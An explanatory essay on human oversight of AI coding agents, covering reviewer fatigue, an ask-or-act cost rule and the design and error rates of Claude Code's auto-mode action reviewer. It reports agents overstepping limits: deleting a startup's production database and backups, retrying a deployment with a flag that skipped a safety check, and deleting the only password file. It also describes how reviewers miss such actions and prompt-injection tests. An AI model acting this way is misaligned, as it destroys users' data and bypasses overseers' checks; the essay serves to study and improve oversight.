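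Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Much of it is the loss of situation awareness, the understanding of what state a system is in and what it is likely to do next. *Human control of AI systems* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Rio–Paris flight 447 as cases where operators could neither find the cause of the failure nor work out a remedy. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), people who move from controlling a machine to supervising it also get worse at predicting its decisions and their consequences. That is a particular problem for anyone who supervises by interruption, because they have to anticipate a bad action in time to stop it.

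Unlike a pilot, the user of a coding agent can usually stop it and think. Bainbridge allowed for this, writing that a person can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Her argument therefore applies less to an agent that edits files in a private copy of a project, and much more to one that can change a live system.

Mitchell and colleagues, who apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and its user has to follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds. They seem right that this makes agents harder to oversee. Their further claim, that using agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them, rests on earlier automation research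 and on early evidence from AI users, some of it self-reported.

People can easily miss flaws in an agent's work even when they are involved in the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced flawed code. Some flaws made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Others passed the check, which the researchers had told participants covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 flaws that passed. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

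Stronger Python programmers caught more of the silent flaws. The six beginners caught 17% of them, and the seven advanced programmers caught 57%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better. This casts some doubt on one of Anthropic's suggested explanations for the rise in interruptions, that experienced users get better at judging when to step in. That judgment may come from knowing how to program, which people practice less when they use an agent.

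A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent flaws in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are small numbers from a laboratory, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for how hard each task was. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but when an agent writes plausible but wrong code, the failure is not obvious.

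People who delegate more could make up for it with other protections, such as restricting what the agent can reach, but Wu and colleagues found no evidence that they do. None of their 110 comparisons between developers' autonomy settings and their use of safeguards showed a link, and developers who gave agents more independence were often also the ones who approved actions without close review. Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review more closely either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The figures are developers' own estimates of their habits, and the sample wasn't representative, but they don't support the idea that experienced users replace close review with other safeguards.

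### When there is no time to interrupt

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental businesses with software for bookings, payments and customer records. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials while working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions.

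In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs explains that the startup's live data and recent backups were on the same volume, and that a single call to Railway deleted everything in nine seconds without any confirmation step. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that some rental firms couldn't find records for customers arriving to pick up their cars. The newest usable backup was three months old, and the founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

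Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published its answer, which said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. A model's later explanation isn't good evidence of what caused its behaviour. The news accounts also rely heavily on Crane and disagree about the agent's instructions. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted an instruction to "clean up unused resources", which doesn't fit well with the claim that nobody asked for a deletion. None of the reports disputes that one call destroyed the database and its backups.

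Interrupting the agent could hardly have saved PocketOS, because someone watching would have had to notice the command, realise the volume wasn't confined to staging, and stop the agent before it sent one request. An approval prompt would have given them time to think, although Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that many people would have approved the command anyway. A token that couldn't reach live data, or backups kept somewhere else, would have limited the damage without depending on anyone's attention. Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. Bainbridge similarly concluded that industrial plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build them if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

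TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation about Claude Code that points to the same difficulty on a developer's own machine. At that speed, someone who took ten seconds to react would already have lost more than 4,000 files.

Anthropic has described some similar actions that its automated check stopped inside the company. In one long-running session, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small units of software running on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic picked these examples to show the check working, so they don't show how often it fails. But people are least likely to be watching during a long session, and even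 someone watching might have taken the second action for an ordinary retry.

### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is the closest thing to a test of these arrangements in real work. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The comparison used only accounts that had opted in to sharing data for training and analysis. Anthropic's model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how harmful the action was and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the harm scale, 0 was a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 was irreversible damage to a whole company. Harm scores of 7 or higher counted as serious. Manual approval had a higher rate of unrequested harm at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

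These sessions aren't a random sample, and the selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 sessions contain serious harm in both modes, and that the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems also flag 150 harmless sessions per 10,000 in manual mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 10 out of 160, or 6.3%. If they flag 390 harmless sessions per 10,000 in auto mode, the share is 10 out of 400, or 2.5%. Auto mode would then look much safer even though the two modes were equally safe. Something like this could happen if the systems flagged sessions because auto mode had blocked an action. The bias could also run the other way. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag or how many sessions each mode contributed, so outsiders can't tell which way the bias runs.

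The accounts are also a selected group, since companies with confidential code are presumably less likely to share their data. The label "manual approval" may also be inaccurate. About half of active command-line users had written allow-rules by then, so a session in manual mode could include commands that no one saw. If Anthropic counted those sessions as manually approved, some of the 6.3% reflects a lack of review rather than careless review.

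The comparison also does not cover bypass mode, in which neither a person nor a second model checks most commands. Anthropic reports no equivalent harm rate for the quarter of interactive sessions that began in that mode.

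## When an interruption is worth its cost

Asking a person to confirm actions lets them catch bad ones, but asking about every action uses up their attention. To balance the two, a designer has to decide for each action whether a prompt is worth the interruption, and a short calculation gives a first answer.

### The ask-or-act rule

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the cost of interrupting the person, and r the chance that the person catches the error when asked. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the person pays c every time, and the loss still happens whenever the action is wrong and they miss it, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. Asking is the cheaper choice when

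p × r × L > c

The left side is the loss that the prompt prevents on average, and the right side is what the prompt costs.

Suppose a coding agent wants to run a script that rewrites a shared test database. The script has a 2% chance of being wrong, in which case repairing the database would take 200 minutes. A person would need half a minute to read a confirmation prompt and get back to work. Acting without asking would lead to an average of 4 minutes of repair work, and how much asking helps depends on who answers.

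| Chance that the person catches the error (r) | Repair time saved, on average | Net gain after the interruption | Chance of error (p) at which asking breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 0.3% |
| 0.136 | 0.54 minutes | 0.04 minutes | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 minutes | −0.3 minutes | 5% |

The 0.136 is the detection rate of Anthropic's paid testers, and 0.05 is roughly their rate after 50 or more prompts. The script is equally dangerous in all three rows, but the prompt goes from clearly valuable to a waste of time.

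Because the terms multiply, halving the reviewer's attention weakens the case for asking as much as halving the danger would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends asking for human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, which covers p and L but not r. A designer who considers only the action will add too many prompts, because each one is easy to justify if the reviewer is assumed to be careful.

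Routine actions rarely pass the test. If an action goes wrong one time in a thousand, a half-minute review isn't worthwhile, even by a perfect reviewer, unless a mistake would lose more than 500 minutes (about 8 hours). With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, the loss would have to exceed about 61 hours.

None of the four numbers is easy to estimate, and r may be the hardest because it depends on the command as well as the person. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players missed 64.7% of the attacks hidden behind "npm run analyze", a command that looks like an ordinary project script.

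Some interruptions also take more effort to answer than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this effort by counting one unit for each question an agent asks, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, so it scores higher than proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve. When human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched the measure 75% of the time.

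With no limit, the agents in that study asked 2.84 questions per customer-service session. Capping them at one to three questions cut the demand on customers' attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. The customers were simulated, so the study doesn't show how real people would feel about the tradeoff. But it suggests that many of the questions were worth little, and that someone who values their time highly would accept the lower score.

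The half-minute figure can also be misleading when people approve without reading. Someone who approves in two seconds spends less time than the 0.2 minutes saved even at r = 0.05, so the rule still favors asking. Rubber-stamping can look worthwhile when each prompt is judged separately, because the harm appears only when the next prompt arrives and the person has got used to clicking.

### Horvitz's version

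The idea of weighing a question's value against the interruption it causes is much older than coding agents. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that monitored people as they read email in Outlook. When a message seemed to be about a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted that, or do nothing. A text classifier, initially trained on about a thousand messages, estimated the probability that the person wanted the help.

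Horvitz gives each combination of what the program does and what the person wants a value between 0 and 1, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose that helping when the person wants help is worth 1, and so is staying quiet when they don't. Opening an unwanted calendar is worth 0, failing to help is worth 0.2, and asking is worth 0.8 either way because it is a small nuisance. If q is the probability that the person wants help, the expected value of acting is q, of staying quiet 1 − 0.8q, and of asking 0.8. The program should therefore stay quiet when q is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%.

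These thresholds depend on the situation. If the person is concentrating and an unwanted question is worth only 0.6, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 40% and 75%. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the person is deeply focused on another task, which raises the probability needed before acting, and that a failure to help is worse when the person is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users could set the values or the two thresholds themselves.

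Horvitz's calculation has no equivalent of r and didn't need one, because LookOut asked people what they wanted, which they can usually answer correctly. To answer an approval prompt, they have to find a fault in somebody else's work. This is much of why a clarifying question can be worth more than an approval prompt that takes the same time to answer. If the agent that wasn't sure whether "old branches" included the shared ones had a 30% chance of guessing wrong, a wrong guess would lose 200 minutes, and the user had a 95% chance of answering correctly, asking would save 57 minutes on average.

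The method was also built for single decisions. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that it doesn't extend to long tasks in which one mistake spoils the steps that follow.

### What the rule has no term for

People sometimes refuse good actions. If they do this with probability f, and each wrongful refusal causes a loss of W, asking adds an expected loss of (1 − p)fW. Suppose the reviewer of the database script wrongly refuses 2% of good actions, and each refusal leads to ten minutes of explaining and redoing. This adds an average of about 0.2 minutes per prompt, enough to turn the tiny gain at r = 0.136 into a loss.

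The person who bears the interruption c is often not the person who would suffer the loss L. For example, a developer can save half a minute by skipping a prompt that would have kept a colleague from losing a week's work. A developer who sets the agent's permissions to suit their own time will choose fewer prompts than the team would want, even if they calculate correctly.

An organisation may also want a person's approval so that someone is accountable for the decision, not only to catch errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes legal controls on agents that would record each approval against a named person, who could then be held responsible even for approving without thinking. A payment or a contract may need a named approver even if that person is unlikely to notice a problem, though recording the name doesn't make them more likely to notice one.

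Average minutes lost is a poor measure of some risks. The formula gives the same result for a 2% chance of losing 200 minutes and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 40,000 minutes, or about 83 working days, since both average 4 minutes. A small company might survive many losses of 200 minutes but not one of 40,000. People also can't reliably tell a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-1,000 risk, and confusing the two changes the answer tenfold. So the rule works best for repairable mistakes that happen often enough for people to count them.

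### When each prompt weakens the next

So far r has been fixed for each reviewer. If r falls as prompts accumulate, each prompt has a second drawback, because it makes the reviewer less likely to catch later problems.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a coding agent. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ prompts is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C prompts the reviewer catches everything. After that, each prompt takes two percentage points off the chance of catching a dangerous action, until it reaches 20% and stays there. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect at the 25th prompt, catches 80% at the 35th and is down to 20% by the 65th.

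Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, and deliberately included many hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. A combination of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran without a prompt, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold therefore let fewer dangerous actions run without review but gave the reviewer more prompts.

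With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones (about 47). Sending 64% of the actions let through 42% (about 35), the lowest share at any threshold. Safety rises with the number of prompts up to a point and then falls, a pattern that Turan calls an inverted U and also found at the other capacities he tried. With a capacity of 10, sending 64% was again best and let through 56% of the dangerous actions, compared with 69% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, sending 72% was best and let through 22%, compared with 39%.

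A hand calculation reproduces most of the result for full escalation. Of 125 prompts, the reviewer answers the first 25 perfectly, the next 40 with declining reliability, and the last 60 at the lowest reliability, letting 80% of dangerous actions through. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, 51% or 52% would get through. Turan's 57% is a little higher, presumably because more of them came late in the sequence. Removing 45 low-scoring actions from the queue lets the reviewer see the remaining ones earlier, when they are more attentive.

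Turan also worked out the best threshold for a perfect reviewer who never tires. He set a penalty of 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything, because the scorer was too weak on hard cases to rely on alone. For the same actions and scores, whether to ask about everything therefore depended on the assumption about the reviewer.

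A prompt's effect on later ones can be large. The script in the earlier example had a 2% chance of error and a 200-minute repair. If each prompt lowers r by 0.02 for all later ones, it raises the expected loss on each of them by 0.08 minutes, or 1.6 minutes over twenty similar prompts. That is more than three times the half-minute that the person notices. If the reviewer doesn't recover between prompts, an early prompt adds the most loss to later ones, and a prompt at the end of the day adds none. Turan's formula leaves out recovery, although the students in the app-store experiment partly recovered.

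### How much the assumed curve matters

Turan acknowledges that the inverted U follows from the formula, and describes it as a result about a plausible model, not a finding about people. No human reviewed anything in the simulation. The 2-point slope, the 20% floor and the capacity are all assumptions, and every result comes from the same 125 actions.

Some evidence supports the direction of the assumption. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, 33.6% of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and people may well underreport this. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses data on radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That is about an eighth of a percentage point per reading, however, and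 Turan's slope is roughly 17 times steeper.

How many actions a person should review depends on how quickly their reliability declines. In Turan's case, suppose all 125 actions go to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. Dropping one early prompt moves each of the 40 actions in the declining stretch forward a place, which raises the reviewer's reliability on each by two percentage points. Since two thirds of the actions are dangerous, the reviewer catches about half a dangerous action more on average. It is therefore better to let an early action run unreviewed if its chance of being dangerous is below roughly 53%. With the radiologists' decline, that threshold is about 13%, so if reviewers tire the way radiologists do, they should review far more of these actions.

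Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues found a similar dependence in simulations. They simulated image reviewers whose accuracy declined after a short warm-up, and trained a system to choose which images to pass to them. Splitting the work between the AI and the reviewer beat leaving it all to either one when the reviewers tired, but not when they stayed above 80% accuracy throughout.

Turan assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, and of the model's assumptions this is the furthest from the evidence on coding agents. If a real reviewer never did better than the 17% that Anthropic's testers managed early in a session, no threshold could stop more than 17% of the danger, and adjusting the number of prompts would matter much less than finding a better reviewer.

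The "dangerous" category is also broad. Turan thought 52 of the 83 dangerous actions should wait for approval, and a careful person would presumably approve some of them. Counting every unexamined approval as a dangerous action getting through is fair if the purpose is to have someone check each action, but it overstates the harm. Two thirds of the set is dangerous, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary coding, where most actions are harmless.

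The weaker conclusion still seems right: prompts about harmless actions have a downside beyond the seconds they take, and a designer who ignores it will ask too often. How much too often depends on a curve that, as Turan notes, nobody has yet fitted to data on people reviewing agents' actions.

### Sharing out a limited reviewer

Machine learning researchers have studied a related problem called "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Early versions deferred whenever the model's confidence was low. Later ones also estimated how likely the person was to be right, since deferring doesn't help if the person would get the case wrong too. That estimate plays the same role as r in the ask-or-act rule.

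These systems mostly treated people as always available. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out an absurd result of this: if one expert is better than everyone else, including the model, the best policy is to send that expert every case. They capped each person's caseload and weighted errors by severity, because missing a fraud is usually worse than questioning an honest payment. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The cap stops the queue from growing, but the method doesn't account for analysts becoming less accurate as they work.

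Another approach is to include queueing delay in the decision to ask a person. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) deals with online content moderation, where each post that the AI refers to a human moderator waits in a queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for a language model that can refer questions to experts. The model should refer a question when the expected harm from its own error outweighs the expert's time plus the delay to the questions behind it.

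The threshold for passing a question to an expert therefore depends on the backlog. Suppose a wrong answer wastes 200 minutes. If passing a question to an expert takes 2 minutes in total, the model should do it whenever it is less than 99% likely to be right. If a long queue raises that to 10 minutes, the model should do it only when it is less than 95% likely to be right. In the experiments, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but became essential once they fell behind.

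Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with any approval system. The system learns whether its answer was right only when an expert checks it. If early luck makes it overconfident about some type of question, it stops passing those questions on and gets no more feedback that could correct it. Their method therefore assumes the worst about types the experts have seldom checked, and asks about them more often at first. A coding agent that stops asking about a type of command could have the same problem, although a broken project will sometimes reveal the mistake.

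In both queueing models, the human's answer is always correct, and a busy expert is only slow. Turan instead treats a busy reviewer as careless, and a busy person answering an agent's prompts is probably both slow and careless. Human attention is also scarce when one person runs several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) show in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that the question the person should answer first then depends on all the others waiting.

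When an agent floods people with requests for approval, the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* either narrows what the agent may do or brings in a second approver. The agent then has fewer chances to do harm, whereas raising the threshold for asking lets more actions through unreviewed.

### Disagreement about what is risky

Setting a threshold on a risk score assumes that each action has a correct level of risk. To test this, Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the three reviewers had used the three labels about equally often, any two would agree on a third of the actions by chance, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that they agreed on about 68%.

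The reviewers disagreed mainly about how much risk to accept. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, which would leave 38 prompts, while the cautious reviewer labelled only 45 safe, which would leave 80. A person who can answer 50 prompts without tiring could handle the pragmatic reviewer's list but not the cautious reviewer's.

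The score is only rough evidence about people. A model played the personas, and its instructions gave them different attitudes to risk, which caused some of the disagreement. Human reviewers might agree more if they had similar jobs, or less if they came from different companies.

People can agree much better about what an action does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked three human annotators to label 120 agent tools by whether each one deletes, sends or spends, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects other people. Their agreement scores were 0.88 and 0.89. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the gap makes sense. The command itself determines whether files are deleted, but whether that is too risky also depends on whose files they are and how much their owner would mind.

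Under the rule, two people can accept the same p and still differ on L and c. A developer working alone on a prototype might put the loss from a bad command at five minutes, while a team with customers might put it at days. They should have different thresholds, and neither is wrong. Testing a scorer against one person's labels therefore partly measures whether it matches that person's tolerance. Turan's own labels matched the majority of the three personas on 74% of actions, so a scorer that matched his labels 95% of the time would have learned some of his preferences as well as which actions are dangerous.

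Users can set their own thresholds, as in LookOut, but many may decline to choose. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Some of them first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, postponing the decision until the prompt appeared. The agent then took 148 actions beyond what these users had requested, 133 of which they had approved when asked.

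## Sorting actions: allow, check automatically, ask or refuse

A permission system can allow an action, have another model check it, ask a person, or refuse it even if a person approves it. Claude Code's auto mode does all four, and Anthropic has published enough about the design to trace one action through it.

### One action from start to finish

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Suppose the user had also asked the agent to correct a setting in the job's script, so that there are several actions to sort.

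The user's allow, deny and ask rules apply first. An ask rule produces a prompt even in auto mode, which suits someone who wants to see every push to a shared server. If no rule matches, the agent can read the script without a check, because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, except a few protected ones, because the user can review those edits later through version control. So it corrects the setting immediately.

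The delete command fits none of these categories, so it goes to the reviewing model, which handles it in two stages. The model first gives a quick one-word yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. This stage should flag a delete command on a shared cluster. The model then gets the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. Only flagged actions get this slower check, and the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage because the two inputs are nearly identical. In the spring both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

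In the reasoned check, the model compares the action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user said. One rule covers deleting something that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. One exception covers jobs that the agent started earlier in the session, but this job was already running. The user said "my job" without saying which, so the model should block the deletion.

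When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of another way to do the same thing. Here the agent could ask which job the user meant. The user gets an approval prompt only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the spring, Claude Code ended the run if nobody was there to answer. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue with other work.

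Anthropic gives the reviewing model the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's explanations, because a claim such as "this job definitely belongs to the user" might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's commands, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A separate scan looks for planted instructions before the agent reads the results. The drawback in this case is that without the search results, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent found the job's number on the cluster or made it up.

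Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. Leaving out the explanations, the results and the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one.

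### Three things that make an action risky

The default rules depend mostly on three considerations, the first of which is reversibility. Auto mode blocks a command to reset a project to its last saved version, on the presumption that it would destroy unsaved work. Claude Code now also checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the reviewing model, because the same command can be dangerous or harmless depending on whether there is any.

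Sorting also depends on whether an action affects anything outside the user's own workspace. The agent may push code to the repository it is working in, but it may not open a request to change another organisation's repository unless the user named it. On a shared cluster, the rules cover commands that could affect other people's jobs. An action that is easy to undo can still fail this test. For example, the user can delete a public post, but people may already have read it.

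The last consideration is whether the user authorised the action itself or only the goal behind it. In another incident, a deployment failed a preliminary safety check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. The user wanted the deployment to succeed, but that didn't give the agent permission to skip the check. Auto mode treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

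Anthropic lists sending code or secrets outside the organisation among the actions that the reviewing model in auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks. Users who want to do it have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own rules of this kind.

Anthropic described more than twenty default block rules in the spring, and its current documentation lists over forty. Many of the additions are narrow, such as one against deleting files in a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name. Longer lists block more harmful actions, but each rule presumably also blocks some harmless work.

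### What the published error rates mean

In the spring Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, on 52 real overeager actions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It published percentages, which work out to roughly these counts:

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
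| Fast filter alone | 850 | 3 | 18 |
| Filter plus reasoned check | 40 | 9 | 57 |

The reasoned check removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms. It also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, and it can't catch any that the filter missed, because it only reviews flagged actions. Anthropic accepted a rise in the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17% in return for cutting the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

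Whether that was a good tradeoff depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The full system would stop about 8 of them and also block 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. With the filter alone, only about one block in ninety would be right. If each of those blocks became a prompt, the user would again have to answer a long series of questions about mostly harmless actions. This is a good reason to send blocks to the agent first, since it can usually handle a mistaken block with one retry, without involving the user.

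Even a 0.4% false-block rate adds up over a long session. If the agent makes 100 calls that need checking, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about one in three. Gusto's own analysis found a denial in roughly 10% of sessions, though some of those denials were presumably correct.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%, because nine misses out of 52 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the sample is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and record it. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing from the test, and those might be harder for a model to spot too.

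### Later tests, and harder ones

In August Anthropic published newer figures, though none come from rerunning the test on the 52 actions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the system in response. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the system to those attacks, this is decent evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

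Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The same models also resisted nearly all the attacks in bypass mode, where the average success rate was 0.09%. This suggests that the models themselves are hard to hijack, so the test could hardly show whether the check adds any protection.

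Auto mode does worst on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, with a margin of error from about 74% to 87%. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose the requests to be ambiguous. But people do write vague requests, especially when they are tired of supervising. The miss rate a user actually sees probably lies between the two figures and depends a good deal on how that user writes.

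*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach causes a specific harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, modestly less than the 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval. But with auto mode the agent safely finished noticeably fewer tasks, 44% instead of 57%, and declined or paused more often. The study used another company's model as the reviewer and a non-Claude agent, so the result applies to auto mode's design rather than the product as people use it. The agent without approval also ran in different software, which could explain part of the gap.

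According to the same study, a reviewer that reads only commands can't always tell whether they are safe. A standard command for clearing out build files deletes whatever the project's configuration specifies, so the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another.

### Why consent is harder to read than danger

When Anthropic examined the overeager actions that its system had let through, it found that in most cases the reviewing model had correctly identified the danger, such as overwriting history or deleting something, but had wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which proposes a set of code changes), and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the history on the server. In other cases it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission.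 Anthropic tried rewriting the model's instructions, but every fix it found caused more trouble than it removed.

Other models would have the same difficulty. Whether a command deletes files depends on the command and the project, but whether the user consented depends on how an earlier instruction applies to an action the user may not have thought of when writing it. People delegate so that they can ask for a result and leave the method to the agent. If the reviewer demands explicit permission for each step, it blocks most of what makes the agent useful, but if it infers permission from the goal, it approves whatever the agent thinks will achieve that goal.

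Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how much agents rely on being told their limits. They wrote pairs of harmless requests that were identical except that one included a paragraph setting out what the agent was allowed to do. With the paragraph, Claude Code never went too far. Without it, Claude Code went too far in 17.1% of cases. (The resemblance to Anthropic's 17% is a coincidence, because one figure is about how often the agent oversteps and the other is about how often the reviewer misses it.)

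In one of the researchers' scenarios, an agent is asked to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the passwords.

Agents evidently respect boundaries that users state, but they often fail to infer unstated ones. Across all 500 scenarios, three agents whose software lets them continue by default overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The same Claude model overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the software it ran in. The surrounding software therefore seems to matter more than the model, although asking first is not the only way OpenHands differs from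 the others.

Users could help by stating their limits in the conversation. If a user says "don't push", auto mode treats this as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the condition for lifting it has been met. But the reviewing model gets the instruction from the conversation, so it may be lost when the software shortens a long session to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

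Delegation can also make it unclear what the user authorised. When an agent gives part of its task to a second agent, the instructions arrive where a user's message would normally go, so they all look as if the user authorised them. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it's still clear that an agent chose it, and reviews the second agent's work at the end.

### Limits that don't depend on judgment

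The alternative is to decide in advance what the agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can use. A mistake can still ruin files inside the sandbox but can't affect anything outside it. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but troublesome to maintain, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

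OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more heavily on a sandbox than Claude Code does. Its network access is off by default, and in the default setup its automatic reviewer checks only requests to leave the workspace. Claude Code's reviewer also checks most commands inside the workspace. Codex therefore needs fewer checks, but the user must be able to recover from anything that happens in the sandbox.

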